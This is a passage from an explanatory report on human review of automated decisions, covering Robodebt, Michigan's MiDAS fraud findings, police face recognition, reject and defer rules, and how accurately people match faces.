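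A program can easily calculate separate rates for each group, so this is not a built-in limit of automation. But the program needs the correct answers and a record of who belongs to which group. Someone also has to choose the groups, and the obvious choices may be wrong. In Robodebt, the people most at risk were those with irregular earnings. A breakdown by sex or ethnicity could have missed them, while one by type of employment would have been more likely to identify them.

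### What automated checks can catch

An automated system can detect some of its own errors. If police connected a face search to prison records, the software could reject any candidate who was in prison when the crime took place. Robodebt's programmers could have made the system set aside the cases of people who had claimed benefits for only part of the year, since annual wages show little about what someone earned in the fortnights when they claimed. Both checks can run without a person judging each case, but someone has to foresee the error and supply the relevant data.

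An automated system can also detect a problem and still respond badly. The EDPS recommends that a welfare system alert a person when income records conflict with what a claimant has declared. Robodebt detected such conflicts, but its rules treated an unexplained conflict as a debt. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of a system with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

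**Image quality.** Software can measure whether a face is sharp, well lit and turned towards the camera, and reject photographs that aren't good enough. This prevents some missed matches and some false matches between blurred faces. It does little to prevent false matches between lookalikes in good photographs, such as those in the British police tests. When the software rejects a photograph, someone still has to identify the person, either from a better photograph or without one.

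**Unusual inputs.** Other programs measure how much an input differs from the system's training data. They can flag an infrared photograph sent to software trained on ordinary ones, or a face mostly hidden by a scarf. The check will generally pass two clear photographs of similar-looking strangers, because neither photograph is unusual. It may also flag members of a group more often if the training data included few of them. That could prevent some errors, but those people would face more delays and requests for proof.

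A second algorithm can catch the first one's errors only when it doesn't make the same ones. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues ran two face-matching algorithms, IR50 and LightCNN, on 5,460 pairs of photographs. IR50 wrongly matched 71 pairs of different people and LightCNN wrongly matched 88, including 33 of the same pairs. LightCNN would therefore have missed 33 of IR50's 71 false matches, or 46 percent, if it had been used to check them.

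The algorithms shared far more errors than chance would produce. Even if only 2,000 of the pairs showed different people, independent errors would have coincided about three times (71 × 88 ÷ 2,000). The errors probably overlapped partly because both algorithms learned from the same collection of about 10 million photographs, and partly because some strangers look alike. The people in the study were also less sure about the pairs that both algorithms had wrongly matched than about those that only IR50 had wrongly matched.

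A second algorithm raises false alarms too. As a check on IR50, LightCNN would have rejected 115 matches, of which 77 were correct and only 38 were false. Cancelling every disputed match would therefore have removed more correct matches than false ones. The proportions would be different in a police search, where nearly all comparisons are between strangers. But in any setting, disagreement shows that one algorithm is wrong but does not show which one.

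A much more accurate second algorithm would avoid most of this trouble. In the British tests, for instance, the Idemia algorithm could have rejected nearly all the strangers that the older Cognitec software reported. But the police could then use Idemia alone, and they would still need a way to find its errors in a much larger database.

An AI reviewer is a model, such as a language model that can also interpret images, that checks another system's proposal. If it receives only the same two photographs as the first system, its value depends on how many errors the two systems share. A reviewer with access to the case file might also find evidence that the proposal is wrong, such as a travel record that puts the suspect abroad or a payslip that contradicts an averaged income. If the file also contains the first system's conclusion, that conclusion may influence the reviewer's answer and make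 it a weaker check.

An AI reviewer can therefore supply independent information without a person, at least where the evidence is already digital. But it also makes errors, so before relying on it, an organisation would have to test it on cases with known answers and count both the errors it misses and the correct proposals it rejects.

### Fraud findings in Michigan, with and without staff

If a program can obtain independent information, it may not matter whether the reviewer is human. Some evidence on this comes from Michigan's unemployment agency, which later reviewed both fraud findings that its computer system had made alone and findings in which staff had taken part.

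The system, called MiDAS, started in October 2013 and searched for conflicts between claimants' reports and employers' records. When it found one, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If no answer arrived within 10 days, or 14 days for people who used paper mail, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had deliberately deceived the agency. It had no way to determine intent, and certain answers led to the same finding even when the claimant also stated that any false information was unintentional.

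One woman, who had stopped claiming benefits the year before, did not respond to a questionnaire in her online account. The agency later demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

According to another opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS also averaged a claimant's income for a quarter across every week of that quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported no income in some weeks.

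The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, which the agency published in 2017, gives the results of a review of 62,784 cases in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
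| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The Associated Press (2017) reported a better-known figure of 93 percent after the state had reviewed 22,427 computer-only cases. The later figure of 85 percent covers more cases.

The agency later withdrew fraud findings in about 44,000 cases that nobody had appealed. Only 4,955 other fraud cases from the period, about 7 percent of the total, had gone through appeals, so the questionnaires and notices brought few of the errors to light. The district court found that many claimants had not learned of the findings until the 30-day deadline had passed. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*), noting that the four remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed before the state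 took any money. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

The difference between 85 and 44 percent may not be entirely due to investigators preventing errors, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. The computer-only cases may have included more people who never answered the questionnaire, and not answering was a poor sign of fraud.

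The review covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it also left out everyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose 85 of every 100 cases sent to investigators were wrongly flagged, the same share as in the computer-only group, and investigators upheld all 15 correct flags. To reduce the share of wrong findings to 44 percent, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 people wrongly accused. But if fewer of their cases were wrongly flagged to begin with, they may have corrected far fewer errors. The published figures are not enough to tell which happened.

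A reversal does not always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, the agency could no longer support a finding based on averaged wages.

Staff involvement could be minimal. Employees who decided cases used the same rules as the software. In one claimant's case, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the log labeled each change of status "batch", meaning an automatic step, and the changes occurred within seconds of one another, outside working hours.

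*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, May 2017) reported that the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. So about a third of all the findings in this group rested on an inference that the US Department of Labor later disallowed, and staff involvement had not prevented it. By May 2017, the agency was reversing such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. In another 15 percent of the reversals, it had contacted the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5 percent it considered information that had arrived after the original decision.

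From July 2015, before Robodebt's online system was ready, staff applied the new approach by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies. Recipients who responded could explain their circumstances to an officer. When recipients didn't respond, staff still relied on the tax data, so manual processing did not supply the missing payslips.

To detect its errors, a system needs independent information and someone or something that can use it to change the decision. A person is often the most practical way to get that information. An employee can telephone a claimant, listen to an explanation that no programmer foresaw and ask for a document that is not in any database. If the employee only repeats the calculation, the review adds expense and looks like a safeguard but provides no new information.

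Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. If courts read that wording literally, an employee's signature will not be enough, and the agency will need evidence beyond the discrepancy.

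## How cases are chosen for human review

An organisation can have people review every case, only the cases where the algorithm is uncertain, or only the decisions that someone appeals. British police check the results of every database face search. In Michigan, most people accused of fraud by computer had to appeal before anyone looked at their case, and few did.

Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 decisions, and 500 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch three quarters of the errors they see and override 2 percent of the correct decisions. The 1,000 most uncertain cases contain 300 of the errors. People appeal 100 decisions, of which 35 are wrong.

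| Who gets a review | Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Right answers overridden | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 375 | 190 | 315 |
| Uncertain cases | 1,000 | 225 | 14 | 289 |
| People who appeal | 100 | 26 | 1 | 475 |

Here, reviewing only the uncertain cases takes a tenth of the work and leaves the fewest errors, because reviewers have fewer correct answers to wrongly override. But cases that are hard for the algorithm may also be hard for people. If reviewers caught only half of the errors among the uncertain cases and wrongly overrode a quarter of the correct answers, they would correct 150 errors and introduce 175, leaving more errors than no review would.

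Appeals cost little, and a person who appeals may bring new evidence, such as a payslip. But appeals don't help people who never learn of the decision, and people rarely appeal an error in their own favour.

### Chow's reject rule

The standard rule for choosing uncertain cases comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on the automatic recognition of printed characters and published it in papers of 1957 and 1970. The algorithm should pass a case to a person when the expected cost of its own error is at least the cost of a review. In the notation of *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), it passes the case on if

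E[ℓ(Y, h(x))] ≥ c

Here *x* is the case information, *h(x)* is the algorithm's answer and *Y* is the right answer, which is still unknown. ℓ is the cost of answering *h(x)* when the right answer is *Y*, E is the average over the possible values of *Y*, and *c* is the cost of a review. If a wrong decision costs £500 and a review costs £20, the algorithm should send a case to a reviewer whenever its chance of error is 4 percent or more.

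The algorithm does not need an exact probability for every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers, in which a review is treated as one-fifth as bad as an error. The algorithm decides alone if the probability of a "yes" is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and otherwise sends the case to a reviewer, so it handles a probability of 0.88 the same way as 0.96.

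When one kind of error costs more than the other, the range of cases that need human review shifts. Suppose a false match costs $100, a missed match $10 and a review $2. Declaring a match is cheaper on average than a review only if the probability of a match is above 0.98, and declaring no match is cheaper only if it is below 0.2. A person should therefore review everything in between, including many pairs for which the algorithm's estimated probability of a match is very high.

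An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers can instead choose the share of cases to review and set the confidence cut-off to match. Computer scientists call this selective classification, and they call the share of cases the algorithm decides alone its coverage.

Chow's rule gives the best result only if the probabilities are right. Developers nearly always estimate these probabilities from data, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against relying on the rule when they do. An algorithm can be confident and wrong, as the previous section explained.

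### Using the similarity score to choose face comparisons

In face recognition, the similarity score can show which comparisons most need human review. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues queued their 5,460 pairs of photographs for review, starting with those whose calibrated scores were closest to 0.5. They then tried moving the pairs on which the two algorithms disagreed to the front.

With the reordering, people could correct 148 errors by reviewing 546 pairs, a tenth of the total, and raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points from 93.5 percent. Without it, reviewing the same number of pairs would correct 27 errors and add 0.4 points. Of the 148 errors, 98 were false matches between photographs of different people, which can make an innocent person a suspect.

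The yield per person is lower, at about nine corrections per 100 individual judgements, because the study averaged three people's answers for each pair. The baseline is also low. IR50, the better of the two algorithms, made 231 errors on its own (95.8 percent accuracy), and combining both algorithms with human review improved on that by less than one percentage point.

The study also showed people only 180 of the roughly 5,100 pairs that both algorithms had judged correctly, so it gives only a rough idea of how many right answers reviewers would change to wrong ones. It treated false and missed matches as equally serious, though police would not.

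Estévez Almenzar's doctoral thesis, *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025), which includes the same experiment, describes the queue as a way to order the work when a person eventually checks every prediction. If the staff run out of time after the first tenth, the algorithm decides the rest alone. The people in the experiment judged the photographs independently of the algorithm, so the results do not reflect how its answers might influence a reviewer.

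### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumes that a review is equally useful in every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe software that is bad at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting this type, the software should decide despite its uncertainty. Their alternative, called "learning to defer", uses past cases to learn when the algorithm tends to be right and when the reviewer does.

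Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss, the quantity that training should make as small as possible, as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} · 1{m ≠ y} ]

The rule *r(x)* is 0 if the algorithm decides the case and 1 if the reviewer does. The right answer is *y*, the algorithm's answer is *h(x)* and the reviewer's is *m*. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. The loss is therefore the share of cases decided wrongly, whether by the algorithm or the reviewer.

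To minimise it, the system should pass a case on when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the algorithm:

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x)

The right-hand side is the probability of the algorithm's most likely answer *k*. The algorithm decides the case if that probability is 70 percent and the reviewer would be right 60 percent of the time. The case goes to the reviewer if the figures are 90 and 97 percent. Chow's rule could not make both of these choices if the penalties for an error and for a review were the same in both cases.

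If a review costs *c*, a case is worth reviewing only if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the algorithm's by at least *c*. When the reviewer is always right, this is Chow's rule.

Developers cannot easily minimise the loss directly, because it counts whole errors and so does not show which small adjustment to the system would help. Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass to the reviewer" as one more possible answer and use a smoother loss for each training case:

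−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(pass)

The system divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers and "pass", and *q* is the weight each option gets. Training increases the weight on the right answer, and also on "pass" if the reviewer was right. In the 70 percent case, with two possible answers, the ideal weights are 0.7 and 0.3 for the answers and 0.6 for "pass", each divided by their sum of 1.6. The best answer gets 0.4375 and "pass" gets 0.375, so the algorithm keeps the case, as it should.

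Training both parts together also lets the algorithm specialise. If reviewers are excellent with one kind of case, a simple algorithm can concentrate on the others. But developers need past cases that include both the right answer and the reviewer's answer. Police Scotland does not track how many of its matches are false, so it has no such data.

Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated reviewers on records of US defendants, predicting who would reoffend. In one test, they reversed 30 percent of the reviewer's answers for younger defendants. The system learned to pass the reviewer more cases involving older defendants and fewer involving younger ones, and its best versions were more accurate than either the reviewer or an algorithm alone. However, the reviewer had the unusual advantage of data showing which defendants had gone on to commit a violent offence, so it already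 had the right answer for them.

Human reviewers' accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. The paper's system uses a reviewer's recent record to decide whether to send them the next case. It was more accurate than standard learning to defer in experiments with simulated reviewers. But the system needs to be told soon after each decision whether the reviewer was right, which is seldom possible with a police match or a decision about a child's safety.

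When there are several reviewers, a system can also learn which one to ask. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), a system learned to send images to the reviewers who knew most about the type of object shown. However, the researchers had created these differences in expertise by adding errors to human answers.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

The main weakness of reviewing only uncertain cases is that nobody sees the errors the algorithm makes with high confidence. This can create a difference between groups where none existed.

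Suppose an algorithm makes 100 errors in group A and 100 in group B. It assigns low confidence to 80 of the errors in group A and 40 of those in group B, and passes these to a reviewer who catches three quarters of them. The reviewer corrects 60 errors in group A and 30 in group B, which leaves 40 and 70. The total falls from 200 to 110, but group B now has 75 percent more errors than group A, even though the reviewer is equally good with both groups.

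In general, if a group has *E* errors, of which a share *s* reaches a reviewer who catches a share *k*, the number left is

E × (1 − s × k)

A better reviewer makes the ratio worse. If the reviewer caught every error, group A would have 20 left and group B 60.

Face searches could have the same problem if police stopped checking every result. Suppose the software automatically accepted every candidate scoring above 0.85 and sent those between 0.80 and 0.85 to an operator. At the rates in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software, 10,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would return a stranger about 990 times, and about 120 of those results would bypass the operator. The same number of such searches for white people would return a stranger about four times, and probably none of those results would bypass the operator. These estimates are based on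 few volunteers, but they show how the group with the most false matches could also have the most unchecked ones.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this kind of effect in five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. They trained standard models and measured accuracy on the cases that the models kept as the confidence cut-off rose. Average accuracy improved in all five collections. For the group with the lowest accuracy at the start, the results were much less consistent:

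- In a task of recognising hair colour, accuracy fell as the model kept fewer cases.
- In three collections, it rose at some cut-offs and fell at others.
- In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65 to 75 percent when the model kept half the cases. The next-worst group went from 77 to 95 percent.

One of the mixed results came from a model that checked chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet.

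Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with a number they call the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Raising the cut-off removes the cases with margins near zero and leaves the confident answers, both right and wrong. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average is 1, accuracy is 84 percent without a cut-off and 96 percent with a cut-off of 1. If the average is −0.25, the same cut-off lowers accuracy from 40 to 32 percent, because more of the confident answers are wrong than right.

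These experiments had no human reviewers and measured only the decisions the model kept, so they do not show how many errors would remain in each group after people reviewed the rest.

### Attempts to correct the imbalance

Jones and colleagues addressed the problem by training the model to reduce its errors in whichever group was doing worst. Raising the cut-off then improved the worst group's accuracy in all five collections, although small gaps remained in two. The method requires developers to know the groups during training.

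Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust an existing model to limit both its unfairness and how often it passes cases on. The adjustment needs only cases without known answers, which can be used to measure how often each group receives a decision, but not how often that decision is wrong.

Sending some confident decisions to a person tackles the problem more directly. The method in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) first looks for suspicious patterns, such as a model predicting a low income for 90 percent of Black people with a master's degree but only 40 percent of other people with one. For each person in such a group, the system then compares the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured group, such as white men. If the prediction looks unfair but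 the model is confident, a person reviews it. This method reduced the differences between groups in the decisions that the model kept. However, if a prediction looks unfair and the model is uncertain, the system reverses it without human review, so that decision is also fully automated.

These remedies also depend on choosing the right groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods because they usually check only broad groups and miss differences between smaller ones. Reviewing a random sample of confident cases does not require choosing groups, but it corrects few errors. In the example above, a random tenth of the confident cases would contain about two of group A's 20 unseen errors and six of group B's 60.

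Being selected for review can also be a disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers systems in which a person decides every case but sees the algorithm's prediction only when the algorithm is confident. Lenders often have less data on minority applicants, so these applicants would more often wait for a loan officer to decide without the prediction. The officer may have no better evidence, since nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay.

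Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show reviewers every prediction and add a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. They consider this easier to defend under UK discrimination law, but say it is uncertain whether it improves decisions. Errors the model makes with high confidence would at least reach a person, although reviewers might check unflagged cases less carefully.

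## How well people judge the faces an algorithm returns

A face search gives the reviewer a list of look-alikes, so the strangers on it are much harder to reject than strangers picked at random. Suppose one person in 100,000 resembles a suspect closely enough to fool a careful observer. About one in 10,000 random sets of ten photographs would include such a look-alike. A database of a million people would contain about ten, and a good algorithm would put them at the top of the list.

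The reviewer also rarely knows anyone on the list. Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, but that ability is a poor guide to how well they match strangers. Zhou, Burton and Jenkins (2021), in *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, found that knowing a face affected accuracy several times as much as sharing the person's race.

### Passport officers and students

The Australian Passport Office searches its database with each applicant's photograph to find people who already hold a passport under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) simulated this task with real passport photographs. An early version of the Cognitec software searched more than a million images, and participants saw the eight most similar faces below the applicant's picture. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked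 face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant among the eight faces or decide that the applicant was absent.

In the first experiment, 36 students worked without a time limit. They were right on 45 percent of the lists for adults and 39 percent of those for children, whose faces change faster. The second experiment allowed 18 seconds per list and included passport staff.

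| Group | People tested | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent. That strategy would never catch a fraud, but comparing its score with people's actual scores shows how often they chose a stranger. The officers used this software at work and checked about 60 lists a day, yet they did no better than the students. Officers with more years in the job were no more accurate. Individual scores among passport staff ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

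The examiners were better mainly at rejecting strangers. On lists without the applicant, their error rate was 25 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Errors were roughly as common on these lists as on lists that included the applicant, which implies that students and ordinary officers picked a stranger about half the time and examiners about a quarter of the time. When the applicant was on the list, examiners were as likely as everyone else to say that nobody matched.

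These figures come from only seven examiners, and the conditions differed from real work. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, so a real officer hardly ever sees a match. An officer who expects no match would probably pick fewer strangers and overlook more frauds. Police operators, by contrast, search for someone they hope to find.

### Forensic examiners and gifted amateurs

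Specialists can do much better with more time and better tools. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 12 of the same person and eight of different people. The professionals had three months and could use their usual methods, while students took the test in one session. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from strong support for "same person" to strong support for "different people".

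The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that someone gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen same-person pair than to a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Group or algorithm | AUC (median for people) |
| --- | --- |
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Staff trained in quicker face comparisons | 0.87 |
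| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Two algorithms from 2017 | 0.85 and 0.96 |

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The 13 in this test had no forensic training, yet the difference between their results and those of the two groups of face professionals could be due to chance.

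When two photographs showed different people, examiners wrongly matched them with the highest confidence 0.9 percent of the time, or in about four of 456 judgements. This is much lower than the error rate on the passport lists, partly because it leaves out less confident mistakes. The photographs also came from a collection of only 507 people, which would contain fewer close look-alikes than a national database.

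Individual results varied widely around the medians. Every group of face specialists included at least one person who did worse than the median student, while at least one fingerprint examiner made no errors. So an organisation can't reliably predict from someone's job title how often they will miss a false match.

Super-recognisers also do well on candidate lists. According to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven of them scored 76 percent on the passport test, compared with 69 percent for forensic examiners and 46 percent for students. Their lead over the examiners could be due to chance.

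Choosing the right individuals is harder. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, invited the entire Berlin police force of about 18,000 to take tests, some of which used authentic police images. Of the 270 officers who finished every test, 68 met a laboratory definition of a super-recogniser. As a group, these 68 did better on all five police tests, but meeting the definition was not a very good predictor of which individuals would excel. Ramon and Vowels also note that researchers disagree about who counts as a super-recogniser, and that almost nobody has studied how such people perform with help from an algorithm.

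### How the best algorithms compare with people

In the 2018 test, the best algorithm beat 73 percent of the face specialists, but 35 percent of the forensic examiners beat it. The choice of photographs may have favoured the newer software. The researchers chose pairs that had been hard for people and for algorithms from 2006, but they did not look for pairs that would be hard for the algorithms from 2017.

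The Federation of American Scientists reports that face recognition errors in NIST's searches of police mugshots fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. In March 2026, the best algorithm for comparing two mugshots missed one genuine match in 500 at a setting that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million. NIST tests only software, so these figures don't directly compare it with people. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reports that in experiments that do, algorithms often score at or near the top of the human range, even when they have to tell identical twins apart.

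A typical reviewer is probably less accurate than the software on clear photographs. The comparison is less certain for CCTV. Even a moderate change in conditions, from mugshots to matching self-service kiosk pictures with visa photographs, raises the error rate of the best mugshot algorithm about 18-fold.

Better software returns fewer strangers' faces, but those it does return are likely to look more like the person being searched for. A reviewer miss rate measured with an organisation's old software may therefore understate the rate with its new software.

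### Why a less accurate person can still help

A person can improve on a more accurate algorithm if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each gives a rating with some random error, and the variance of the error is *h*² for the person and *m*² for the algorithm. If the errors are independent, the average of the two ratings has an error variance of

(*h*² + *m*²) / 4

This is smaller than *m*² whenever *h*² is less than 3*m*². Averaging therefore helps as long as the person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the algorithm's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3. If they are perfectly correlated, averaging helps only when the person is more accurate than the algorithm.

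In the 2018 experiment, the researchers converted the best algorithm's scores to the scale that people had used and averaged them with one examiner's ratings. The median AUC rose to 1, higher than for two examiners together.

In the 2025 study, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues examined when combining a person's judgments with an algorithm's improves accuracy. They used ratings of 84 face pairs by 73 people, including students and forensic examiners, and averaged each person's ratings with the scores of one algorithm. The algorithm alone had an AUC of 0.947. The combinations had a mean AUC of 0.962, but about a quarter of them did worse than the algorithm alone. People improved the result if their own AUC was no more than about 0.09 below the algorithm's, and most of those further behind made it worse. When the researchers combined ratings only within that limit and otherwise used the algorithm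 alone, the mean rose to 0.969 and no result fell below 0.947.

The limit comes from the same answers used to measure the improvement, so it may not hold elsewhere. On the 20 pairs from the 2018 test, the limit was about twice as wide. An employer would also have to test its staff to know whose ratings to use.

A police operator's rejection rules out a candidate, however high the similarity score, because police do not average ratings. If the software must return a match and the operator must accept it, even a poor operator can only reduce the number of false matches, since the operator cannot add candidates to the list. The operator may also reject the right person, but a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy in this way can still protect innocent people.

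### Why another experiment found few false matches

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found that people performed much better than in the passport study. Their study included 126 pairs of different people that at least one of two algorithms had wrongly matched. People who judged the same pairs repeated only six of these errors, or 4.8 percent. They also correctly rejected all 90 pairs of different people in a sample that both algorithms had judged correctly.

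The two studies are compatible, because their tasks differed in several ways. The passport test gave people eight chances to accept a stranger. If a reviewer had a 4.8 percent chance of accepting each face, and the eight decisions were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.048)⁸ ≈ 33%

This accounts for much of the difference between 4.8 percent and about half. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also averaged three people's answers for each pair, which cancels out some individual mistakes, so a single reviewer would probably make more. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photo cards and accepted 14 percent of the cards that showed someone else.

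The strangers in the 2025 experiment were also less alike. Their photographs came from a pool of 600 people, while the passport software could choose look-alikes from more than a million images. Some of the algorithms' false matches even paired people who seemed to differ in gender or ethnicity, and participants were more confident in these cases than when the two people seemed similar in both respects. Police operators can seldom rely on such differences, because most false candidates in the British test had the same gender and ethnicity as the person in the probe image.

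The participants tended to answer "different people". They rejected about 30 percent of the pairs that showed the same person, although the algorithms had also missed many of these. A cautious reviewer makes few false matches but misses more genuine ones. But in the passport test, people showed little overall preference for either answer.

Police searches resemble the passport test more closely. The software chooses from millions of images, and an operator may see up to 50 candidates. An operator who sees a single candidate above a strict threshold has fewer chances to make a mistake, but that candidate may be an exceptionally close look-alike, so it would be unsafe to assume that the operator misses only 5 percent of the software's false matches.

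The experiment supports the worry that human reviewers struggle with some of the same faces that algorithms do. People were less certain about strangers the algorithms had confused than about strangers the algorithms had told apart. They also made more errors on same-person pairs that both algorithms had missed. The Federation of American Scientists goes further and warns that people cannot identify many face recognition errors, because software tends to fail on cases that are also hard for people. For false matches, the size of this overlap seems to depend on how closely the strangers resemble each other.

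### The other-race effect

People tend to be less accurate with faces from racial groups other than their own, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Most studies of it test memory, but an operator compares two photographs on a screen. In *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022) tested this kind of matching by asking 70 Asian and 70 White participants in the UK whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The table gives the share of different-person pairs that participants wrongly judged to show the same person.

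| Faces in the photographs | Asian participants | White participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 25% | 37% |
| Black | 24% | 21% |
| White | 25% | 21% |

The effect was large for Asian faces, but for White faces the gap was small enough to be due to chance. White participants were no worse at judging Black faces than White ones, although the sets of photographs may not have been equally hard. The experiment had no Black participants, so it could not test whether Black people would have done better with Black faces.

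The effect may arise because people learn to tell faces apart by seeing many of them, much as software learns from training data, or because they pay less attention to individuals outside their own group. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation. Participants who were good at telling apart faces of their own race were also good with other faces, and they spent no more time on own-race faces. The gap was also smaller among Asian participants who had lived longer in the UK, although a second task, in which people sorted photographs into piles, showed no such link.

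Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found a less regular pattern. White participants were wrong on 10 percent of pairs of white faces and 45 percent of pairs of Black faces, while Black participants were wrong on 55 percent of the white pairs and 4 percent of the Black pairs. But Black participants did best on Asian faces, with 2 percent errors, and Asian participants did better on Black faces than on Asian ones. Most of the pairs were ones an algorithm had got wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday error rates.

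The passport study found the reverse of the usual effect. Participants were right on 52 percent of lists for non-Caucasian applicants and 48 percent for Caucasian ones. White, Dunn and colleagues suggest the database was responsible. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more Caucasian faces to choose from and could find closer look-alikes. On a real candidate list, the make-up of the database may matter more than the reviewer's own race.

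Choosing reviewers for their ability may reduce the other-race effect. Robertson (2019), in *Super recognisers show an advantage for other race*, tested Caucasian participants and found that super-recognisers kept their advantage with faces of other races. Davis (2020), in *Perceptual Tuning Through Contact*, tested 583 White participants and found that those with a better memory for faces generally showed a smaller other-race effect. Adding a second reviewer from another racial group would be of limited help, because in the matching experiment, pairs of strangers that confused Asian participants also tended to confuse White participants, especially when the faces were Black or White.

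### Whether reviewers repeat the algorithm's pattern

A reviewer could narrow or widen the gap in false matches between groups. Software may give two Black women a high similarity score because it has not learned the features that distinguish them. A reviewer who can see those features will easily reject many of these false matches. A false match between two white people at the same threshold may involve a much closer likeness, since the software is better at telling white faces apart. In that case, the reviewer would miss a smaller share of the false matches for Black women, which would narrow the gap.

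A reviewer who has seen few Black faces may have the same weakness as the software, and would then miss a larger share of the errors in the group for which the software already makes the most. The experiments on people do not show how common this is in police work, because none measured reviewers' miss rates by group on the results of a police search. Measuring them would require search results from the software and database that police use, with the correct answer known for each search.

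### What remains after review

Among searches for people who are not in the database, the share that end in a false match after review is

remaining error = FPIR × reviewer miss rate

The miss rate here is per search, so a reviewer who accepts even one stranger on a list as a match has missed the error. At a threshold of 0.80, the older Cognitec software had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.04 percent for white volunteers and 5.5 percent for Black volunteers. The table applies these rates to 10,000 searches for each group, with three assumptions about the reviewers.

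| | White | Black | Gap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False results from the software | 4 | 550 | 546 | about 137 |
| Left if reviewers miss 20% in both groups | 0.8 | 110 | about 109 | about 137 |
| Left if reviewers miss 50% in both groups | 2 | 275 | 273 | about 137 |
| Left if reviewers miss 20% for white people and 30% for Black people | 0.8 | 165 | about 164 | about 206 |

These are rates from a laboratory test, used only for illustration, and the white figure depends on a single volunteer.

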